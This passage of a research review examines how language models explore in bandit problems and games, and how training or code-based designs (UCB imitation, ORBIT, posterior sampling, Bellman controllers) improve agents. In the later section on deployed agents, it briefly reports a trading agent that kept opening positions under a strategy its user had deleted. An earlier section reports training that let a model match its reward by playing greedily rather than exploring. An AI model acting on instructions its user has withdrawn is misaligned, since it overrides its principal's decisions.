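The general idea had already worked on transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) trained from scratch. Algorithm distillation, introduced in 2022, trains a transformer on the histories of a learning algorithm. The decision-pretrained transformer, introduced in 2023, learns to predict the best action from a record of past interactions. Lin and colleagues point out that many such models were trained on narrow data, which limits how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. Later studies therefore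 started from pretrained language models, which encode much more knowledge of the world.

### Copying UCB

The most direct method is to train the model to imitate a good algorithm. Nie and colleagues recorded runs of UCB and trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice from the history so far. Fifty runs of a 20-arm problem, at 1,000 rounds each, provide 50,000 choices to train on.

This training raised Flash's win rate on plain bandits from 27.7% to 65.6% with raw histories. That is above the 60.0% of the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with a summary, but well below UCB's 90.6%. On the film problems, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 89.3% with algorithm-guided support, close to LinUCB's 96.4%, though code had already done most of the calculation in that setting. With raw histories, the win rate on the film problems reached only 28.6%.

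A shorter history wasn't always better for training. On plain bandits, Flash had a win rate of 28.3% after training on a condensed format. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether this format was the summary or the algorithm-guided version, but untrained Flash had a higher win rate with either.

Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on much more data, 32,000 UCB runs of 50 rounds, and it matched UCB's regret whether or not the examples included UCB's calculations. Being very small therefore doesn't prevent a language model from carrying out a good bandit strategy over 50 rounds.

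Copying works only if someone already has a good algorithm to copy, and it can be fragile. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on written UCB calculations from problems with rewards of 0 or 1. On problems with negative rewards, which were absent from that training, the model made simple arithmetic errors and often didn't use its own results.

### Learning from its own runs

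Reinforcement learning needs no expert to copy. Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 reason and choose an arm, then adjusted its weights to make reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten arms that the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points and its regret had fallen, but it still did worse than UCB. Adding a reward of 1 during training each time the model tried a new arm raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%. With this added reward, a person again supplies part of the exploration rule.

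Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, select whole runs instead. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model plays the same problem several times, writing out its reasoning.
2. A program calculates the regret of each run, which it can do because the researchers built the problem and know the true averages.
3. The model trains on the runs with the lowest regret, including the reasoning in them.

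But a run can have low regret through luck. A player who picks an arm at random and never switches has zero regret whenever that arm is the best one, while a careful explorer always incurs some regret by testing the other arms. With enough attempts per problem, the lowest-regret run would choose the best arm in every round. In such runs the first arm chosen is always the right one, so a model trained to imitate only them could learn to stay with whatever it tried first.

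In practice, the method didn't have this effect. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B had fewer early suffix failures after training, and GPT-4o mini, which had kept choosing all the arms about equally, learned to explore first and then concentrate on fewer arms. But the evidence for lower regret on bandits is weak. Comparing final regret before and after training, with 50 runs for each open model, gave a p-value of 0.28 for both, which means that differences at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time if training had no effect. For GPT-4o mini, the p-value was 0.089.

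Some of the larger gains came on problems where the model sees the reward of every action and so doesn't need to explore. On one of these, Gemma's average regret fell from 28.5 to 12.1. Park, Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method recovers a standard algorithm, but the proof covers only this kind of problem.

### Better averages and greedier play

*When Greedy Wins* examines both how trained models behave and how much reward they earn. It compares imitation of UCB's written calculations with reinforcement learning under three rewards: the bandit's own noisy reward, a score based on the true average of the chosen arm, and a point for each choice that matches UCB's. Training used runs of 50 rounds. The table gives test results for the 7B model on 64 five-armed problems of 300 rounds, with a summarized history. Suffix failures are counted from round 150.

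| Player | Average reward | Rounds on best arm | Greedy rounds | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 4.7% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6.2% |
| Trained on bandit reward | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 4.7% |
| Trained on true averages | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 6.2% |
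| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9.4% |

Every trained model earned far more reward than the untrained one but also had more suffix failures. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that training made the models greedier and more likely to give up on the best arm early.

The first half of this conclusion holds, but being greedier was mostly an improvement. The untrained model avoided suffix failures by continuing to spread its choices, and it earned less than any other player in the table. UCB also chooses the leading arm in 95% of rounds. The model trained to match UCB had suffix failures in six of 64 runs (9.4%), compared with three for UCB, a difference that could easily be chance. The untrained model had none, and a split of six to none would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

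The model's written reasoning gives a better reason for concern. In 98% of its explanations, the model trained to match UCB used a formula close to UCB's, with one change:

$$\bar{\mu}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_a}} \quad \text{became} \quad \bar{\mu}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log (n_a+1)}{n_a}}.$$

Here $t$ is the round and $n_a$ is the number of times the model has chosen arm $a$. For an arm with two tries and $C = 0.5$, UCB's bonus grows from 0.70 in round 50 to 0.84 in round 300, so UCB eventually returns to an arm it has neglected. The learned bonus stays at 0.37 until the model chooses the arm again. If the leading arm's total stays higher, the model never returns to the neglected arm.

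This may do little harm in a short run. The simplified UCB that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used as a baseline also has a bonus that depends only on the number of tries, and it stopped choosing the best arm in only 2% of 100-round runs. Over a very long run, though, UCB needs the growing bonus to avoid permanent mistakes.

Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute the change to what the training rewarded. Late in a run, UCB nearly always chooses the leading arm, so a model can match most of its choices by doing the same. UCB explores in too few rounds to correct this. Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but made mistakes in the calculation. Training therefore removed a rule that the model could already state.

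### Rewarding a useful failure

ORBIT, the method of Lin and colleagues (February 2026), treats three consecutive attempts at the same game as one unit of training. The hidden word or the mines stay the same across attempts, and the record of earlier attempts stays in the model's prompt. The model's reward is the number of attempts it wins.

For each game, the model produces four such runs, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. Suppose the runs win 0, 1, 1 and 2 attempts. The average is 1, so the last run scores +1 and the first −1. If the last run lost its first attempt and won the next two, training still reinforces the moves in the lost attempt, because the score applies to the whole run. A first attempt that fails but reveals where the mines are can therefore be reinforced more than a lucky win that reveals little. Ordinary training on single attempts would give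 the same failure a reward of 0.

The training games were rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed hidden habits, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified Blackjack. Lin and colleagues then tested the models on two games left out of training, a maze and Mastermind. In the maze, the player sees only the four neighboring cells and has nine steps per attempt. In Mastermind, the player has three guesses per attempt to find a three-digit code, and learns after each guess how many digits are correct and how many of those are in the right place. The table shows the share of 256 games of each that Qwen3-8B won on its third attempt.

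| Training | Maze | Change | Mastermind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | | 0.27 | |
| Single attempts | 0.45 | +0.23 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Three attempts (ORBIT) | 0.55 | +0.33 | 0.59 | +0.32 |

The comparison with single-attempt training matters most because both models practiced on the same games. The whole gain on Mastermind depends on training across attempts, but on mazes single-attempt training produced about two thirds of the gain and most of the change in exploration. After losing the first maze attempt, the untrained model visited 1.6 new cells on the second, compared with 4.1 for the single-attempt model and 4.7 for the ORBIT model.

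There is still plenty of room for improvement. A Mastermind code is three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are only $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ codes. By the third attempt the player has feedback from six guesses, and a perfect reasoner should always win.

Larger models gained more, mostly on the later attempts, and the 14B model matched GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. For this comparison of sizes, however, Lin and colleagues reported whichever version of each model from the first 100 training steps did best on the test games, which somewhat favors the trained models. The 8B results in the table don't have this problem because they come from the final version.

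*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes a similar method, LaMer, which also has the model reflect on its earlier attempts. LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% in Minesweeper and 19% in a simulated web shop.

### How far the training carries over

It is fairly well established that training on one set of bandits carries over to slightly different ones. Nie and colleagues trained Flash on easy five-armed problems, and its win rate on hard 20-armed ones was 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model given a summary. The models in *When Greedy Wins* kept regret close to UCB's in runs six times longer than those in training, and did fairly well when the rewards changed from 0 or 1 to continuous numbers or the reverse. On the new reward type, the models that had learned from the bandit's rewards were less consistent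 than the one trained to match UCB.

Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, tested transfer between very different tasks. Their method, PAPRIKA, trains Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own more successful runs on ten groups of tasks, including twenty questions, murder mysteries and Battleship. They left one group out of training at a time and tested the model on that group. In the bandit group, the model has 20 pulls and then names the best arm. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 62% without any bandit training. Only the final answer counts, so the model has to collect the right information but doesn't have to balance collecting information against earning reward.

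PAPRIKA barely helped on Mastermind when that game was left out of training, whereas ORBIT succeeded. ORBIT's training included Wordle, which gives nearly the same kind of feedback about which letters are right and which of them are in the right place. That similarity can't fully explain ORBIT's success, because PAPRIKA's training included Wordle too, as did the single-attempt training that made Qwen3 slightly worse at Mastermind. PAPRIKA's version of Mastermind is harder, with a four-digit code, so its result isn't directly comparable with ORBIT's.

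Neither of ORBIT's test games has noisy feedback. A wall in the maze is always there, and a guess in Mastermind always gets the same answer. The results therefore show that a model can be trained to learn from its failures in an unfamiliar deterministic game, but not that the same training would help it decide when to repeat an unreliable laboratory test.

### Was the ability missing?

A model that explores well after training may have lacked the ability before, or may have had it and seldom used it. Training a model to copy UCB can't show which is true, because the good behavior comes from outside the model. Methods that train on a model's own runs are more informative, since they can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that PAPRIKA needs a base model that produces good runs within a reasonable number of tries. PAPRIKA's gains suggest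 that Llama 3.1 8B could already gather information sensibly in some attempts.

ORBIT provides similar evidence. Its prompt explains that the task will repeat and tells the model to use what it learned from earlier attempts, yet the untrained 8B model won only about a quarter of its third attempts. Training on other games doubled that share in 100 updates of 64 runs each. That seems too little training to create the skill of reasoning from feedback, and more likely to have taught the model to apply a skill it already had. But Lin and colleagues put far less effort into finding a better prompt than into training, so nobody knows how much of the gain a prompt could have produced.

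Smaller models may really have lacked the ability. In *When Greedy Wins*, training with a reward based on the arms' true averages improved the 7B version of Qwen2.5 on five-armed bandits, but not the 3B version. The 3B model improved only when training rewarded it for matching UCB or gave it UCB's calculations to copy. Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute the 3B model's failure to the difficulty of working out which early choices led to later rewards. The same failure would also occur if the model explored well too rarely in its own runs for training to reinforce that behavior.

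The early conclusion that models might need training has therefore held up for small models, but task-specific training isn't always necessary. GPT-5.2 did as well as the 14B ORBIT model without it, and GPT-6 Astra later mastered far harder games as released. However, Tajwar and colleagues expected in early 2025 that developers would soon train language models by reinforcement learning on a growing range of tasks. If the general training of these commercial models included games with repeated attempts, they may already have had much of the practice that ORBIT provides.

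## Which parts of a decision-making agent should the language model perform?

A language model that explores badly by itself may still be useful in an agent that leaves exploration to ordinary code. The code can count results and follow a fixed rule without mistakes, and the model can read text and suggest things nobody has programmed. Researchers have tested several ways of dividing the work.

| Design | What the language model does | What ordinary code does |
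|---|---|---|
| Exploration oracle | Lists a few options | Runs UCB on the list |
| Posterior sampling | Keeps notes, guesses how the environment works, acts on the guess | Calls the model for each step in a fixed order |
| Reward prediction or features | Predicts rewards, or turns text into numbers | Chooses the action |
| Proposals with a statistical test | Suggests what to try | Decides what passes |
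| Solved decisions | Writes the replies that the code can't | Makes the decisions that keep coming up |

### Listing the options

UCB has to try every arm at least once, which is impossible if an arm can be any sentence. Harris and Slivkins therefore ask a model for a short list of options and run UCB on that list for 1,000 rounds. They call a model used this way an exploration oracle. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the model defines the arms and the code supplies the sampling strategy.

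The first task uses 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films. The model picks 10 or 19 films for each person, and a recommendation succeeds with a probability equal to that person's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The table shows the expected number of successes in 1,000 rounds.

| Who made the list | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Mistral 7B | 735 | 675 |
| Random choice | 570 | 600 |
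| One random film per genre | not tested | 617 |

Both models clearly beat the random lists, but the score depends more on the average quality of a list than on its best film. If one film's mean is 0.2 above that of nine equal rivals, UCB with its standard bonus picks it in only about 30% of the 1,000 rounds. A list of generally well-liked films would therefore do well. Telling the models to ignore popularity changed little. Since the only baselines were random lists, it isn't clear that the models did better than a program that lists the films with the highest average ratings.

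In the second task, GPT-4o reads the abstract of a research paper and suggests titles. The reward is how close a suggestion is in meaning to the real title, measured by their embeddings. In six physics categories, lists of five titles scored 0.68 to 0.83, while a search program that could only offer the titles of other papers scored 0.39 to 0.52. But a single suggestion from GPT-4o scored 0.63 to 0.81, so most of the success came from summarizing the abstract well rather than from having several options to explore.

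The third task uses open questions, such as what makes a life fulfilling, with a deliberately contrarian answer as the target. Four models scored about 0.5 to 0.6, while the random baseline scored below 0.1. That baseline picks random points in an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so it would score close to 0 on any question.

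Harris and Slivkins acknowledge that the alternatives to a language model are often weak in these tasks. This weakness is the best argument for using a language model. A program that doesn't understand text has no good way to pick five sensible sentences out of all possible ones. In Wellocate, where a program could generate candidates, the opposite arrangement helped, with the program listing untried candidates and the model choosing among them.

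### Carrying out the steps of a proven algorithm

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, give the model much more to do. They start from posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, which extends Thompson sampling to Markov decision processes. The standard version keeps a probability distribution over the ways the environment might work, stored as tables of numbers. Theirs keeps the same information as text and uses a separate model call for each step:

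1. One call reads the notes, which record what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and writes down one specific guess about how the environment works.
2. Another call chooses every action in the next episode as if that guess were true.
3. After the episode, a third call revises the notes to fit what happened.

In the word game Wordle, for example, the notes describe which letters are possible in each position, and the guess is a single word, which the agent then enters. The model isn't prompted to explore, but its guesses vary while the notes leave the answer uncertain, and each wrong guess rules out some possibilities. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats this loop as a template in which a known algorithm determines how to combine the model's roles.

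Arumugam and Griffiths first ran GPT-4o on the five-armed hard instance, 20 times for 100 rounds. When the guessing step used temperatures of up to 1, the guesses usually favored the arm with the most successes, so the agent often behaved like Greedy. At 1.2, its regret was lower than Thompson sampling's, but Arumugam and Griffiths warn that 20 runs can't establish which is better. There is no reason to use a language model for this step in a plain bandit, because one line of code can draw exactly from a beta distribution.

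The evidence for posterior sampling is stronger in the language-based tasks. One was a lock with 720 possible codes, which the agent had eight attempts to open, and another was Wordle. In both, posterior sampling had lower regret than three other agents built from language models. One of these was Reflexion, in which a model writes itself advice after each attempt. Early on, the model mostly advised trying untested letters without explaining how. Another was the random-selection method of Monea and colleagues, which did worse on the lock when it kept fewer past attempts. This makes sense because every failed code contains information. In Wordle, the best rival agent was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when the rival used a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

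The method failed on a small problem with random outcomes. In RiverSwim, a swimmer can always go downstream for a reward of 0.005 or try to swim upstream toward a reward of 1, with each attempt succeeding 35% of the time. With three positions in the river, GPT-4o's regret grew almost linearly, while OpenAI's o1-mini did about as well as the standard algorithm. Adding a fourth position made o1-mini's regret linear too. The notes kept giving some probability to moves that never happen, and the model often chose the wrong action even when its guess about the river was accurate.

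RiverSwim fits in a small table, so the standard algorithm can run as code. The text version is useful when nobody can write such a table. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025. GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar games by keeping its own notes, without anyone assigning it these roles, so current models may need less of this structure.

### Predicting rewards or supplying features

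Berdica and colleagues leave the choice of action to code and ask the model only to predict rewards. The program asks for the same prediction several times at temperature 0.6, then gives each arm a score,

$$S(a) = \hat{\mu}_a + \hat{\sigma}_a,$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the average prediction and $\hat{\sigma}_a$ is the standard deviation of the predictions. It picks the arm with the highest score. This is UCB with disagreement among the model's answers as the exploration bonus. The disagreement needn't reflect how little data there is, however. If the model makes the same wrong prediction every time, the bonus is zero and the arm gets no extra exploration.

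The prompt used to get predictions made a large difference. When rewards depended on text features, a single prompt about all the arms gave a regret of 2.6. A separate prompt for each arm gave 17.2, worse than the 11.5 from letting the model choose an arm directly. On Banking77, which has 77 similar categories, asking about all the arms together was much less accurate than letting the model choose. It was also the slowest method, because the model had to write a score for every category.

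Separate prompts also require a lot of computation. With 77 categories and five predictions for each, a single decision takes 385 answers from the model, whereas a numerical algorithm needs only one embedding of the question.

From these results, Berdica and colleagues derive a two-step test of whether a bandit problem needs a language model at all:

1. Consider what determines the reward. If predicting it takes a judgment about the text that goes beyond similarity of meaning, use a language model. If it depends only on numbers or structure, even in a non-linear way, a numerical algorithm is enough.
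2. If the answer is unclear, run LinUCB on embeddings of several lengths. If its accuracy levels off near the language model's at a short or medium length, the language model isn't worth the cost.

How LinUCB learns depends on how many numbers represent each text. With 2 to 16 numbers, it learned quickly but stopped improving at a low accuracy. With more numbers, up to 768, it became more accurate but needed more rounds.

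They call the first step a heuristic rather than a formal test. The second step takes orders of magnitude less compute than running a language-model agent, but it requires knowing how accurate the language model is, so someone has to run the agent at least briefly. The test is also based on results from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A stronger model might be worth using on more problems, though it would also need more compute per decision.

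A model can also supply features without predicting anything. In *OLIVIA*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that handles requests by calling software tools. The model writes its reasoning as usual, but LinUCB picks the tool. LinUCB's context is the model's last-layer activations just before the model would name a tool. The model's weights stay fixed, and only LinUCB learns from the results.

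Yu and colleagues tested two small models on four sets of tasks, scoring how well the chosen tools matched a reference answer. OLIVIA beat the same model choosing its own tools in all eight comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.27 to 0.37, with Qwen3-4B. In seven of the eight, OLIVIA also beat a method that keeps written notes on past tasks. A small model's activations therefore contain information about the right tool that the model doesn't fully use.

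### Proposing while a statistical test decides

An agent that can judge its own proposals may keep trying until one looks good by luck. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) studies this problem in the search for investment factors. A factor ranks stocks by some characteristic, such as recent price changes, in the hope that the ranking predicts returns. Its daily score is the correlation between the ranking and the next day's returns. A good factor's score averages only 0.02 or 0.03, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so it can take years of data to tell a good factor from a worthless one.

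In their design, the agent proposes factors and a fixed test decides which ones enter the portfolio. The agent can't change the test, which uses only market data from after the proposal. It works like a series of bets. Each factor starts with a capital of 1, and after $t$ days its capital is

$$W_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 + \lambda_s X_s),$$

where $X_s$ is the score on day $s$ and $\lambda_s$ is a stake fixed before that day's result. (The actual test first adjusts the scores for any dependence on the previous day's.) If the factor predicts nothing, its capital doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. To allow for up to 2,000 candidates, the first factor to pass needs 20 × 2,000 = 40,000. This guarantee holds for any proposer that has no information about future returns.

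The high threshold makes the test slow. For a factor with an average score of 0.03 and a stake of 0.8, the logarithm of the capital grows by about

$$0.8 \times 0.03 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.8^2 \times 0.12^2 \approx 0.0194$$

per day, so reaching 40,000 takes $\ln(40{,}000)/0.0194 \approx 546$ trading days.

Qu and colleagues compared three proposers: a script that cycles through families of factors, a bandit algorithm, and a language model. They ran each with the fixed test and with three flawed alternatives, using about ten years of Chinese stock data. The table shows the average number of false admissions (accepted factors whose average score was below 0.015) per run.

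| Rule for accepting factors | Script | Bandit algorithm | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed betting test | 11.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary significance test, repeated daily | 86.2 | 38.4 | 37.4 |
| Betting test whose threshold falls with time | 105.2 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
| Accept everything after 126 days | 196.0 | 189.8 | 78.0 |

When every proposal was accepted, the language model made far fewer bad proposals than the script, so it has some judgment. But a sound test reduced errors much more than a better proposer did. With the fixed test, the language model and the bandit algorithm found about the same number of good factors, and both found more than the script. All three proposers drew from a fixed library of factor families, so the study mostly tested how well the model divided its proposals among those families, not whether it could invent a factor.

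The case for using the betting test is weaker than the case for using some test. Qu and colleagues also applied a conventional significance test once to each candidate, 500 days after it was proposed, and corrected for the number of candidates. With four families of factors, the conventional test made 16.4 false admissions, compared with 11.7 for the betting test. With nine families, it made 41.4, compared with 9.8. But with four families, the conventional test's portfolio had better returns for the risk taken than the betting test's. The portfolio that accepted every candidate also did better than the betting test's, partly because it could start investing much earlier.

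Testing the language model on past data is also a problem because it may have learned about those years in training, which would violate the condition that the proposer knows nothing about future returns. The guarantee would apply to the model in live use, but not to these replays.

### Solving recurring decisions once

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) take most of the decisions away from the model. They found that a customer-support agent keeps facing the same decisions even though the conversations differ. In 1,721 logged conversations about faulty phones, the agents sent 18,254 different messages, but the decisions depended on only 69 distinct states. The last 179 conversations added no new states.

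They call their design a Bellman language model, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation describes the best action in each state of a Markov decision process. They build and run it in four steps:

1. Simple text-matching rules turn each logged conversation into a series of states. A state records the kind of problem, whether it is fixed, anything that blocks a repair, and which checks remain.
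2. A program counts how often each action led to each outcome and how much it cost.
3. A standard algorithm, such as dynamic programming, uses these numbers to work out the best action in every state.
4. In new conversations, a controller carries out the solved decisions and passes every other turn to the language model.

For example, suppose asking whether the customer is abroad takes one turn and finds a fault 75% of the time, while checking the network setting takes two turns and finds a fault 50% of the time. The question finds 0.75 faults per turn and the network check finds 0.25, so the controller asks the question first.

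The table shows results on 114 support tasks with simulated customers. Qwen3.8-27B has downloadable weights, and Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the strongest commercial models.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with the solved decisions and message templates in its prompt | 99 | 19.4 |
| Controller with no language model | 90 | 0 |
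| Controller with Qwen | 102 | 4.9 |
| The same, with checks in random order | 97 | 6.5 |
| The same, with checks in the solved order and Qwen reasoning before it replies | 112 | 0.8 |
| Opus alone | 111 | 17.0 |
| Controller with Opus | 113 | 0.6 |

In 76 of its 83 failures, Qwen handed the customer to a human while there was still something to try. The controller blocks these early handovers and ensures that no check is skipped. This explains most of the improvement, because a random order of checks worked almost as well as the order computed by dynamic programming. For Opus, which rarely failed, the main benefit was a lower cost per conversation, which fell from $0.49 to about $0.01 in a later set of tests.

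Solving for the best decisions did help in a test of ordering stock under uncertain demand. The program scored 0.625 without any language model, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. Better estimates of demand and delivery times raised the score of a standard ordering rule from 0.445 to 0.531, and solving for the best orders accounted for the remaining increase to 0.625.

A language model still did much of the work behind these results, by writing the algorithm in advance instead of acting as the algorithm. Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent under the researchers' direction, wrote the controllers, including their text-matching rules and message templates.

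### What the designs share, and where they fail

In most of these designs, the model supplies knowledge about the world, while code keeps the records and controls how much the agent explores. Vatsa and Eiers tested this split in a simulated coding task with known probabilities. When a model chose each step, a task took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes on average. When the model only estimated the probabilities and a program worked out the best steps, it took 29.9 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. The model's estimates were good enough to plan with, but it chose steps less well than the program did. The earlier result that models are worse than linear regression at picking the best action from data is another reason to leave the calculation to code.

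The code can't make up for a missing option. If the best film on a list has a mean of 0.7 and the best film in the catalogue has a mean of 0.9, UCB loses at least 0.2 per round however well it explores the list. Arumugam and Griffiths ran into this problem in a customer-service task, where GPT-4o first listed the possible causes of a complaint. Sometimes the list omitted the real cause, and posterior sampling can't settle on a cause with zero probability. When the researchers added the real cause and let GPT-4o decide how likely it was, the agent did far better than the agents it was compared with. The list can also come from outside the model. Vatsa and Eiers took their checks from the company's troubleshooting guide, so the controller also helped with faults missing from its training data. On 60 such tasks, it raised Qwen's score from 22 to 42.

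The code also needs a reward that arrives in time and measures the right thing. OLIVIA learned from feedback after every step on whether the chosen tool was in the reference answer. A deployed agent wouldn't normally have this feedback. In a simulation, Yu and colleagues found that the method picked the best action 98% of the time with feedback after every step, but 36% of the time when feedback came only at the end of each task.

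Qu and colleagues' test had a different problem with its reward. It scored factors by the next day's returns, but momentum, the tendency of rising stocks to keep rising, paid off only for investors who held the stocks for a month or longer. The test therefore rejected nearly all the momentum factors, including any that would have been profitable over those longer periods.

Finally, a designer has to be able to list the problem's states and actions in advance. Vatsa and Eiers also tried their method on a coding agent that fixes reported bugs in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Most of that work is writing new code, which can't be listed this way. The controller could have handled only 15% to 22% of the agent's turns, compared with nearly all of Opus's turns in phone support. With the controller, the agent fixed the bug in 19 of 63 attempts, no more than with a simple rule that stopped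 it at the first passing test. Vatsa and Eiers calculated the shares of turns by replaying a controller over the agents' existing logs, so a designer can check how much of a job consists of recurring decisions before deciding how to divide it.

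## What do failures on small test problems imply for deployed agents?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied bandits because they expected the results to matter elsewhere. They call the ability to solve a bandit a prerequisite for harder reinforcement learning tasks, and they expect similar exploration failures in more complex settings. Gurjar and colleagues describe the bandit as a minimal "unit test", a programmer's term for a check on one small part of a system. The argument has three steps:

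1. A bandit is a special case of sequential decision-making, with only one state.
2. An agent that fails on the special case can't be relied on for sequential decisions in general.
3. General-purpose models therefore need help, such as training or outside code, before they make decisions under uncertainty.

The first step is true by definition. The second is true if "relied on" means having a guarantee, but the third needs more than that.

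### A missing guarantee and a typical failure

UCB has a guarantee that limits its regret on every bandit with fixed means and rewards between 0 and 1, including the problem that suits it least. Someone who deploys a model usually cares more about its average performance on the problems it will meet. If $R_\nu(T)$ is the regret on problem $\nu$ and $D$ describes how often each problem comes up, these two quantities are

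$$\max_{\nu} R_\nu(T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim D}\,[R_\nu(T)].$$

Frequent suffix failures on one five-armed bandit show that the first quantity is large for that model and prompt. They are weak evidence about the second unless similar problems are common in $D$. For example, a model could stop choosing the best arm in half of its bandit runs and still be excellent at fixing software.

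A guarantee is still valuable because testing easily misses rare failures. Suppose an agent gets stuck in 2% of its tasks. Twenty test runs would show no failure about two times in three, but the agent would get stuck in about 200 of 10,000 deployed tasks. UCB's proof also covers untested runs, as long as the problem meets the proof's assumptions.

Copies of one model may also fail together. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave eight copies of Claude Opus 5.5 the same open-ended prompt to build market predictions and stake virtual money on them. The copies' daily results had a correlation of 0.81, so together they carried as much information as

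$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.81} \approx 1.2$$

independent agents. Some of this correlation comes from the market they shared, but copies of another model, Kimi K3, had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.51.

The third step of the argument therefore works only if deployed tasks also resemble bandits in the ways that make models fail. There are four common reasons to doubt that they do.

### Do deployed tasks resemble bandits?

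Bandit tests remove the knowledge that makes language models useful. An advertisement's picture and wording give some idea of how well it will do before anyone has clicked on it. *Creative4U* (2025) built a model that uses this information to select advertising images, and reports a click rate 2.4% higher than with a bandit algorithm's selections in live tests on Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. This shows that the information is useful, but the model was built for the task, so a general-purpose model might not do as well.

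Knowledge gives an agent a better starting point, but it doesn't replace checking. Austin and colleagues found that models can do badly when they trust a misleading label. An agent whose first impression is right 95% of the time will usually do well, but if it doesn't check that impression, it has no protection in the other 5% of cases.

A second objection is that much real feedback is exact or comes with an explanation. A software test that fails will normally fail again on the same code, and its error message often points to the faulty line. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games shows that a model can learn a lot from exact feedback.

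Even exact feedback doesn't ensure that an agent recovers from a mistake. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents at 12 points where an earlier attempt at a command-line task had failed. Three versions of GPT-5.6 tried to recover by retrying, verifying the current result, or replacing the agent. Each version tried each method eight times per starting point, for a total of 864 runs. When the method was chosen based on one trial of each, the later success rate ranged from 1.4% for the Luna version to 8.3% for Sol. The model failed to follow the recovery protocol in 487 of the runs, so the low rates mostly reflect that problem rather than a poor choice of method.

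Deployed agents also have tools and memory, which bandit tests usually leave out. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more than 60 tools, a workspace for notes and programs, and $80,000 to run a simulated shop. The agent must pay for stock before it knows what will sell, and demand signals are noisy. Fifteen models ran the shop ten times each, and 51% of the runs lost money. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with an average of $188,488. A scripted strategy that updated its demand estimates after each day's sales reached $436,195, more than three times the profit.

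The script's designers also built the simulator, which may have helped them. Many of the models' losses had little to do with exploration. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country despite different shipping costs and tariffs, and sold 98 of 142 orders below cost. Tools helped some agents recover. On day 19 of another run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its earlier program, sold off slow-moving goods, paused its advertising and wrote a new program to set prices.

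Memory can preserve mistakes as well as lessons. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed two groups of trading agents for about three months in total. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, though this correlation was weak and doesn't show that memory caused the lower earnings.

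The fourth objection is that models improve quickly. This is a good reason not to apply GPT-4's failure rates to current models, but progress on one kind of task doesn't always carry over to another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, yet Gemini earned more in the simulated shop.

Strong recent models can also lose to a conventional method. In Bencsik and colleagues' experiments, agents started with $10 and bet it over four rounds on predictions they made from disguised data about futures, a type of financial contract. Under matching prompts, the average return was 20.2% for Opus 5.5, 11.1% for Kimi K3 and 2.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The organizers' benchmark model returned 28.2%, more than any agent. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never placed a bet, some because they ended their turn while still building their models. These controlled experiments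 didn't include any GPT-6 model.

### Which tasks are most like bandits?

Deployed tasks differ in how noisy a single result is, how often the same choice comes up, how long feedback takes, and how easily names or descriptions can mislead.

| Task | Noise in one result | Repetition | Delay | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code against tests | Usually almost none | A few attempts per fault | Seconds or minutes | Limited, since error messages describe the fault |
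| Troubleshooting for customers | Some | The same faults keep returning | Minutes | Customers may misdescribe the fault |
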